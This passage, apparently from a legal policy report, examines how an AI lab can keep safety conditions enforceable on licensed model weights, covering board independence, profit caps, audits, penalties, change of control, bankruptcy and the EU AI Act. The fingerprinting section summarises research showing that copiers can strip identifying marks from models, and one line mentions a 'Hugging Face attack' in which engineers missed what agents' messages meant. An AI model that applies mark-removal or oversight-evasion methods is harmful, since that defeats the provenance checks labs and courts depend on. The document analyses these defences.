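In the 2026 law article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss doubts that such arrangements protect the public. People with formal control still need money, computing power and knowledge, and whoever supplies these can pressure them. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. The events of November 2023 fit this argument well.

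Weiss adds that independent directors may be less competent than the people they supervise. A company can release a dangerous model because its managers want the money or because nobody noticed the danger. Outsiders with no shares may judge more fairly when money is at stake, but they usually know less about the technology than its inventors, so they may be worse at spotting danger. The Hugging Face attack seems to have involved a failure to notice danger, at least in part. If OpenAI's engineers did not understand what the agents' messages meant, part-time directors would probably not have understood them either.

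#### Why profit caps are easy to avoid

A cap is supposed to make investors less eager to put profit before safety. Weiss argues that it often fails because large technology companies invest for other reasons, such as early access to a new technology or a market for their own products.

Suppose a cloud company invests C$10 million in the lab's spin-off, and a cap limits its return to three times that sum. It can gain at most C$20 million from its shares. But if the spin-off also rents C$60 million worth of computers from the cloud company, at a profit margin of 30 per cent, the cloud company earns another C$18 million, which the cap does not limit. A safety rule that halved the spin-off's use of those computers would reduce that profit by C$9 million, so the cloud company would still have a reason to oppose the rule.

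OpenAI has since abolished its caps, but its investors have the same mixture of interests. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit from OpenAI's growth without selling their shares.

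Weiss also thinks caps can make investors too cautious about money. An investor who can't share in a very large success has less reason to accept lower profits now for stricter safety that might pay off later.

Weiss warns that unusual structures may also drive away the capital and talent that responsible AI work needs. OpenAI raised its $122 billion with the Class N share in place, so investors will accept such a right from a company they badly want to own. A small lab can't count on the same acceptance, because its investors have other choices.

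#### The campaigners' reply

The best case for keeping formal control comes from the campaign against OpenAI's first plan. In April 2025 AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates were among those who signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not simply to build AGI. On this view, a nonprofit that gives up control can no longer serve its purpose if the business and the public need different things, even if it receives billions of dollars to give away. They also said that surrendering control would breach the directors' duty to the public.

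In a second letter, Not For Private Gain explained why a public benefit corporation is a poor substitute for nonprofit control. Its directors don't have to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation requires it. The campaigners also argued that a nonprofit's control gives the attorneys general a way to oversee the business. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all of that oversight if the nonprofit had become an ordinary minority shareholder.

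Weiss doubts that a disinterested director can resist the people who supply the money. If the director gives in, an attorney general who doesn't depend on those investors can still go to court, which partly answers that doubt. The OpenAI campaign is evidence that this matters, since the company kept the nonprofit in control after the attorneys general stepped in. But the campaigners also found that the foundation seems to have no oversight staff, which supports Weiss's point that legal power isn't enough.

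Weiss's argument is most convincing for powers whose use threatens the whole company. When a board dismisses a popular chief executive, the staff can leave and the investors can stop funding the company, so the board may have to reverse its decision within days. Refusing one release does much less damage. If the spin-off loses three months of sales on a new predictor, its engineers are unlikely to resign, and most investors would rather wait than write off their shares. No revolt was reported after the committee's two delays at OpenAI.

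The lab should therefore reserve the right to appoint directors and to veto a few dangerous acts, such as delivering weights or weakening the guardrail. It also needs some independence from the people it may have to refuse, including enough savings to cover lost royalties. If the cloud company that invested in the spin-off also runs the lab's computers, the lab should find a second supplier before it needs to use the veto.

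## Detecting a breach and acting when the licensee is sold or fails

A lab can act on a broken safety condition only if it finds out about the breach. A lab that hosts the model sees each request, but one that has delivered the weights has to rely on reports from the licensee, audits, disclosures by employees, and any copies of the model that turn up elsewhere.

### How a breach comes to light

Usage reports cost the least. Each month the company could send the lab the number of requests, the number the guardrail blocked and a list of the machines that ran the predictor. If the guardrail blocked 2 per cent of requests every month until May and 0.1 per cent in June, the chemists may have moved to a safer family of compounds, or someone may have found a way round the guardrail. The lab can't tell which from figures the company reports itself, but it knows what to ask an auditor to check.

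An auditor can rarely check everything. Suppose the company has 1,000 registered projects, and in two of them chemists ran the predictor without the guardrail. If the auditor examines 50 projects chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of those two is only about 10 per cent. The auditor can improve those odds by starting with projects that had many blocked requests, or none at all.

The auditor also has to examine the machines that run the predictor, because the company could show a server with a working guardrail and run the predictor without it on another. The auditor should compare the list of machines with purchase records and network traffic, and choose which ones to inspect. If the company can dismiss an auditor who finds problems, the lab should appoint the auditor and bill the company.

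Employees may know about breaches that the logs don't record. But the company's employment contracts probably forbid its chemists to discuss research with outsiders, so the licence should require the company to let them speak to the auditor and to tell them how to do so. US law protects an employee who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but that doesn't clearly cover telling a nonprofit lab about a broken contract. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of its AI Act, but not every breach of the licence would breach the Act.

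### Marks that identify a copied model

If the weights leak, the lab may find a suspiciously similar model on sale and want to prove where it came from. To prepare, the lab can train its own model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. Researchers call this a fingerprint, although it identifies the model by its behavior and not by the exact contents of a file.

For the predictor, the questions could be five invented compounds that no chemist would have reason to make. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 in 100 chance of matching each answer, it would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching all five. The lab could put a different set in each licensee's copy to find out whose copy had leaked.

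Some methods can identify a model without training a mark into it. *TRAP*, one of the techniques in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, searches for a string of text that makes one model give a chosen answer while other models answer at random. It still works after minor changes to the model. *CTCC* (2025) instead trains in a mark that depends on a connection between several turns of a conversation. The mark is designed to survive further training, merging with another model and the removal of parts of the network.

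A determined copier can still defeat most marks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had mostly tested marks against ordinary changes, and seldom against someone trying to hide a copy. Its attacks defeated all ten of the recent schemes they targeted while keeping the model useful. As *iSeal* (2025) explains, the copier has a large advantage because it controls both the weights and how the model runs, while the lab usually sees only the answers.

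*iSeal* also warns that using a mark can make it useless afterwards. Once the lab has disclosed a secret question and its answer in a lawsuit, another copier can train the model to forget them. The lab should therefore keep several marks in reserve. Some older methods let people falsely claim a model by searching for questions that happen to produce a match, so the lab should also deposit its secret questions with a neutral third party before delivery.

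These studies tested language models, so their results may not carry over exactly to a toxicity predictor. In general, a match is good evidence that a model is a copy, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it isn't. A match also doesn't show whether the guardrail was on or how anyone used the answers.

### When a penalty is too small to deter

Suppose the company would save $2 million by disconnecting the guardrail, because its chemists would no longer wait for someone to review blocked requests. It has agreed to pay $5 million if the lab discovers this, and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is therefore $0.5 million. A company that cared only about money would gain $1.5 million on average from the breach, so the clause wouldn't deter it.

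The expected cost of a breach has to exceed $2 million. The lab can raise it by increasing the chance of discovery, the agreed sum, or whatever else the company loses when the lab finds out. In the last two rows of the table, the company also loses a licence that would have brought it $12 million in future profits.

| Chance of discovery | Loss if the lab finds out | Expected cost | Does it deter? |
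|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| 40% | $5 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $20 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $17 million, including the licence | $1.7 million | No |
| 15% | $17 million, including the licence | $2.55 million | Yes |

Raising the agreed sum seems the easiest option but is legally risky, because even $5 million could look like an unenforceable penalty if the breach cost the lab only C$200,000. More auditing is legally safer but costs money. In the example of the 1,000 projects, the auditor would have to examine about 225 to have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two bad ones.

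Threatening to end the licence as well makes deterrence much easier, because the chance of discovery then has to rise only to 15 per cent, which takes about 78 projects. But this works only if the company stops using the predictor when the licence ends. A company that expects to keep running its copy in secret will not count the $12 million as a loss.

The table's expected costs are correct only if the lab collects on every breach it discovers. If it wins only half of those cases, because it runs out of money or the evidence is weak, each expected cost falls by half.

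By the same calculation, a company with a 10 per cent chance of being caught would pay $0.5 million on average for hiding a breach, so it has a financial reason to keep quiet if reporting the breach would cost more. The lab should charge much less for a prompt report. It shouldn't waive the payment for a deliberate breach, though, because the company could then disconnect the guardrail, save its $2 million and report itself without paying anything. The lab could instead make the company hand over what it saved.

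Most companies are not this calculating. Many would keep the guardrail on because they signed a contract, or because their chemists don't want to poison anyone. A $5 million penalty will not deter someone who wants a weapon. Penalties mainly influence ordinary companies tempted to save time.

### From notice to deletion

When the lab suspects a breach, it should first secure the evidence. If an auditor has copied the logs, the lab can still use them even if the company later loses or deletes the originals. The lab should then send the company a notice that names the broken condition, states the facts, sets a deadline and tells the company to preserve its records. A court can penalise a party that destroys evidence when it knows a lawsuit is likely.

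The deadline matters because a licensee can appear to cooperate for years without complying. In August 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that promotes free software, asked the television maker Vizio for source code, the human-readable form of a program, which it said the software's licence required Vizio to supply. According to the Conservancy's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*, Vizio sent six versions, none of which would fully compile into a working program. The Conservancy answered with six detailed reports. Vizio stopped replying in January 2020, and the Conservancy sued in October 2021, more than three years after its first request.

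A safety lab can't wait that long. It should suspend the licence on the day it has good reason to think the guardrail is off, and end the licence if the company misses the deadline or has done something it can't undo. After that it should refuse further fees, because the company may argue that the lab forgave the breach by taking its money.

If the company keeps running the predictor, the lab has to ask a court for an injunction within days, because judges treat a long delay as a sign that the harm is not urgent. A lab that has agreed to arbitrate disputes should make sure the contract still lets it go to court for an emergency order.

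The final step is to get the weights back or have the company delete them. But the company can return one copy and keep another. To prove that no copy remains, an auditor would have to search every server, backup tape and laptop, including those of contractors. Searching for the file's fingerprint finds only unaltered copies. The company may also have trained a smaller model on the predictor's answers, and that model contains none of the original file.

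Regulators have the same difficulty. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and accepted a sworn statement as confirmation. A false sworn statement is a crime, so the officer who signs it has a strong personal reason to check. The lab can make checking easier by requiring the company to register each copy from the first day and to encrypt the stored weights. Destroying the key then disables every encrypted copy, though any unencrypted copy made earlier would still work.

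The company should delete its copies only after the auditor has secured the logs, because otherwise it would destroy the evidence of what it did. Until the dispute is over, an independent expert can keep one sealed copy of any version the company modified.

### Who else can sue

The lab may be short of money or unwilling to confront a large customer, so it would help if someone else could enforce the conditions. The Vizio case may decide when someone who isn't a party to a software licence can enforce it. Vizio's televisions run on the Linux operating system, whose licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes the software to make the source code available. The Software Freedom Conservancy bought the televisions in shops and is suing as a customer, not as an author of the software. It argues that the GPL is a contract made partly for the benefit of customers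 like itself.

Vizio replied that only copyright owners could enforce the licence, and that federal copyright law overrode the contract claim. In 2022 a federal judge, Josephine Staton, rejected the second argument and sent the case back to a California state court. She reasoned that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so the claim had an "extra element" that copyright lacks. The state judge, Sandy Leal, agreed with her on copyright in December 2023. According to DLA Piper (2024), Leal left open whether a buyer may enforce the licence.

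Copyright law doesn't require anyone to run a guardrail or report an incident either, so these rulings support a lab that sues for breach of contract when a licensee breaks a promise to do these things. The rulings don't bind other courts, but they fit the advice to write each condition as a separate promise about conduct.

On 23 December 2025, Judge Leal held that Vizio did not have to let customers reinstall modified software on their televisions and keep the sets working, because nothing in the licence required it. The Conservancy says it never asked for that. A lab should therefore spell out every duty in its licence, since one that requires a company to "supply" a guardrail with each copy may not oblige it to leave the guardrail running.

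The latest ruling, in February 2026, sent the main questions to a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* reports that the judge considered buyers' rights unsettled, partly because the two sides dispute what the licence's drafters intended. They also dispute the facts behind Software Freedom Conservancy's second argument, that Vizio made it a direct promise through a menu on the television. The trial was due to start in August, but in mid-November 2026 the Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026".

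The Conservancy wants a court order that makes Vizio hand over the code, and is not asking for money. A safety group would probably want the same kind of order to enforce a guardrail. Baker Botts points out that a nonprofit suing over a principle may struggle to show how the breach harmed it, and a safety group would face this difficulty too.

A lab can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming in the contract who may enforce the conditions. California courts consider, among other things, whether benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract, and a clause can settle this point by stating that it was. The drug company might accept a single named organisation, such as a university institute that may act if the lab does not respond to a serious breach within 30 days.

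### When someone buys the licensee

The lab chose the drug company because it trusted the people who ran it. If a weapons manufacturer buys the company, the licence may come under the control of an owner the lab would have refused. Most licences forbid the licensee to assign (transfer) them without consent, but a buyer can often get control of the company without transferring the licence.

The usual method is a reverse triangular merger. The buyer sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the licensee and disappears. The licensee remains the same legal entity and keeps all its contracts, but the buyer now owns its shares.

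Roche, a Swiss drug company, bought BioVeris in this way in 2007. Meso Scale Diagnostics sued, because its agreement with BioVeris's predecessor barred either side from assigning it "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent. It alleged that within months of the merger Roche had dismissed all 200 BioVeris employees, closed the plant and told customers that BioVeris's products would be discontinued. In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery thought that such a merger might in effect be an assignment, but in 2013 it decided that it was not (Gallardo, 2013, *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions*). BioVeris had survived and kept its own contracts, so it had not assigned them to anyone. The court treated the deal like a purchase of shares, which Delaware law does not regard as a transfer of the company's contracts.

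A federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion in 1991. Oracle had licensed software to D&N Systems for D&N's own use and forbidden any transfer without Oracle's consent. D&N then merged with a subsidiary of Sybase, survived the merger and changed its name to SQL Solutions. The court held that the change of ownership transferred the licence, as National Law Review's *Delaware and California Courts Split as to Whether a Reverse Triangular Merger* (2013) explains. The Delaware court declined to follow this decision, but a federal court in New Jersey cited it with approval in 2012.

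The licensor is in a stronger position if the original licensee disappears in the merger. In *Cincom v. Novelis* (2009), a company reorganised itself through several internal mergers, while the licensed software stayed on the same computer. According to Lorman's *Licenses Do Not Automatically Transfer in the Merger or Sale of a*, a federal appeals court still found copyright infringement because it presumed that a licence of intellectual property can't pass to a new company without consent. A lab can't rely on this presumption for weights that copyright may not protect.

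All these disputes turned on clauses that didn't mention a change of owner. The Delaware court observed that Meso Scale could have negotiated for one that did, as Kaduboski (2013), in *Delaware Clarifies Impact of Common Merger Structure on Contractual Anti-Assignment Clauses*, notes. For the predictor, it might read:

> A Change of Control occurs when any person gains, directly or indirectly, more than half of the Company's votes or the power to choose most of its directors, by merger, share purchase or otherwise. The Company must tell the Lab at least 30 days beforehand. The licence ends on the Change of Control unless the Lab has approved the new owner in writing and the new owner has signed the safety conditions.

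"Directly or indirectly" covers a sale of the company's parent, and "by merger" covers the method Roche used. The company will object that a small lab could hold up a sale worth billions. The company could still go ahead with the sale without the predictor, but the lab could abuse its position by demanding a fee for its approval. The lab can reassure the company by promising to charge nothing, to answer within 15 working days, and to refuse only for safety reasons listed in the contract.

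### When the licensee goes bankrupt

A company that is running out of money may lay off the people who maintain the guardrail, and its creditors may want to sell everything it has, including computers that hold the weights. Under American bankruptcy law, a clause that ends the licence as soon as the company becomes insolvent is an unreliable precaution.

Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company, or a trustee who takes charge of it, keep or reject a contract under which both sides still have duties. After a bankruptcy case has begun, the other side generally can't end the contract just because a clause allows termination on insolvency or bankruptcy. Congress wanted to stop suppliers from abandoning a business that might still recover.

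An important exception applies when the law outside bankruptcy lets the licensor refuse a new licensee. The trustee then can't transfer the licence without the licensor's consent, and a clause that ends the licence on insolvency may be enforceable. Non-exclusive patent and copyright licences usually fall under this exception.

Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company needs the licensor's consent to keep a licence for itself. Catapult planned to keep its patent licences while being bought through a reverse triangular merger. In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Catapult needed the patent owner's consent because a transfer would have required it, even though Catapult planned no transfer. Two years earlier, the appeals court in Boston had let Cambridge Biotech keep its patent licences from the Institut Pasteur while a direct competitor of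 the institute bought its shares. That court found no actual transfer, and the licences had no clause on changes of ownership. If only secrecy and a contract protect the predictor's weights, the exception may not apply.

Bankruptcy also brings an automatic stay, which stops creditors and others from seizing the company's property or cancelling its contracts without the court's permission. Even sending a termination notice can violate the stay. If the guardrail is already off, the lab should immediately ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay, which the judge can do without a full hearing if needed to prevent irreparable damage.

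The lab can prepare by tying its rights to safety lapses that usually come before bankruptcy. The licence could end if the company stops paying the auditor, has no safety officer for 30 days or runs the predictor without the guardrail. A termination that takes full effect before the bankruptcy case begins generally stands. If the company is already in bankruptcy and wants to keep the licence, it normally has to repair its breaches and show that it will comply in future, so the lab can insist on a working guardrail as part of this.

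Canada similarly bars anyone from ending a contract with a company that is restructuring its debts merely because the company is insolvent. There too, a clause triggered by a safety breach is more useful than one triggered by the company's finances.

### When the lab itself fails

A nonprofit may close while its licensees still have the weights. Its contract rights are part of its property, so whoever takes over that property can enforce them if the contracts allow the transfer. A charity that closes in an orderly way normally has to give its remaining property to another charity or use it for a similar public purpose. But the recipient may be a hospital or a food bank with no experience checking a licensee's logs.

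If an American lab goes bankrupt, the trustee's job is to get money for creditors. Selling the weights to the highest bidder may bring in a lot more than suing a paying licensee over a guardrail, which brings in little. Limits on how a charity may transfer its property still apply in bankruptcy, and a state attorney general can object to a sale. These limits protect the charitable purpose in general and may not secure any particular safety condition. Creditors can't force an American nonprofit into bankruptcy, so its directors usually have time to plan.

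If the trustee rejects a licence, § 365(n) also lets the licensee keep using patents, copyrighted software and trade secrets on the existing terms, as long as it keeps paying. The drug company would keep the predictor, and the old limits on its use should still apply. But the lab would no longer have to update the guardrail or answer requests for approval. If the contract requires both, the company would be unable to comply or could easily ignore the requirements.

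The lab should choose a successor while it still has money. Each licence can state that the licensee agrees to let a named nonprofit take over the lab's rights if the lab closes. The successor needs the list of licensees, the secret marks, a copy of the guardrail, the keys for any sealed copies and a budget. If checking one licensee costs $30,000 a year and the lab has five, two years of supervision would cost $300,000. The lab could put that money into a separate fund before it gets into difficulty, because a bankruptcy court may reverse a payment the lab makes once it is insolvent.

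### Taking the money back

An investor can punish a company's breach by withdrawing money instead of suing. The Gates Foundation does this with its programme-related investments, which are loans, share purchases and guarantees that serve its charitable aims. Gates Foundation (2026) valued them at $572 million at the end of 2025. A company that receives one must promise "global access", which generally means making the resulting products available and affordable to people in poor countries. Under the foundation's *Global Access Statement*, a partner may have to sign a separate agreement on these commitments.

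When the Gates Foundation buys shares in a company, the contract typically includes a withdrawal right. If the company breaks its access commitments, the foundation can require it to buy the shares back or find another buyer. American tax law gives the foundation a reason to use this right, because such an investment has to serve a charitable purpose. If it stops doing so, the foundation has both "the right and obligation to claw back its investments", according to ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail their COVID-19*. For grants, the foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* require the recipient to repay the amount the foundation determines it used in material breach.

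A lab or its donors could attach the same right to money they put into a spin-off. Suppose they pay $10 million for shares, and the company then weakens the guardrail and has to buy the shares back. If new investors will pay the same price, the company loses only some time and legal fees. If they have heard about the breach and will pay 30 per cent less, the company has to sell shares worth $14.3 million at the old price to replace the $10 million. The other shareholders lose about $4.3 million, and nobody has to prove how much the breach harmed the lab.

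The right is weakest against a company with no cash. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), a Delaware court refused to make a software company pay investors about $67 million for their shares. The company's charter promised to buy the shares back, but the company could not lawfully spare the money. An investor may also hesitate to bankrupt a company whose products it wants people to have. ImpactAlpha argued that the access agreements failed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when poor countries struggled to get vaccines. An investor also loses its influence as a shareholder once it sells its shares, so a lab should keep its licence conditions separate from its investment.

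### The EU as a backstop

If every private remedy fails, a public regulator may still be able to act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

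The Commission enforces the Act, not the lab's contract, so it has no reason to intervene if a licensee breaks a condition that the Act doesn't contain, such as the 72-hour report to the lab. Its enforcement powers are also directed at the provider, the organisation that puts the model on the market, which in a licence dispute may be the lab itself. A licensee that modifies a model can become a provider too, but under the Commission's guidelines the modification must normally use at least a third of the computing power that went into the original, and disconnecting a guardrail uses almost none.

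The predictor in the example probably falls outside these rules. It only scores compounds, so it is hardly a general-purpose model, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. LawZero has mentioned a complete alternative to ChatGPT as a possibility, and that model would be much more likely to be covered. If it posed a serious risk, the Commission could order its withdrawal, but that would not erase the copies people had already downloaded.

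The police may be a better fallback for enforcing the ban on weapons work. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its member states to make developing chemical weapons a crime, and the resulting law applies to a chemist whether or not the company has a valid licence. A lab that finds evidence of weapons work should report it immediately, and the contract's confidentiality clause should expressly allow this. No comparable criminal law requires a drug company to keep a guardrail switched on.
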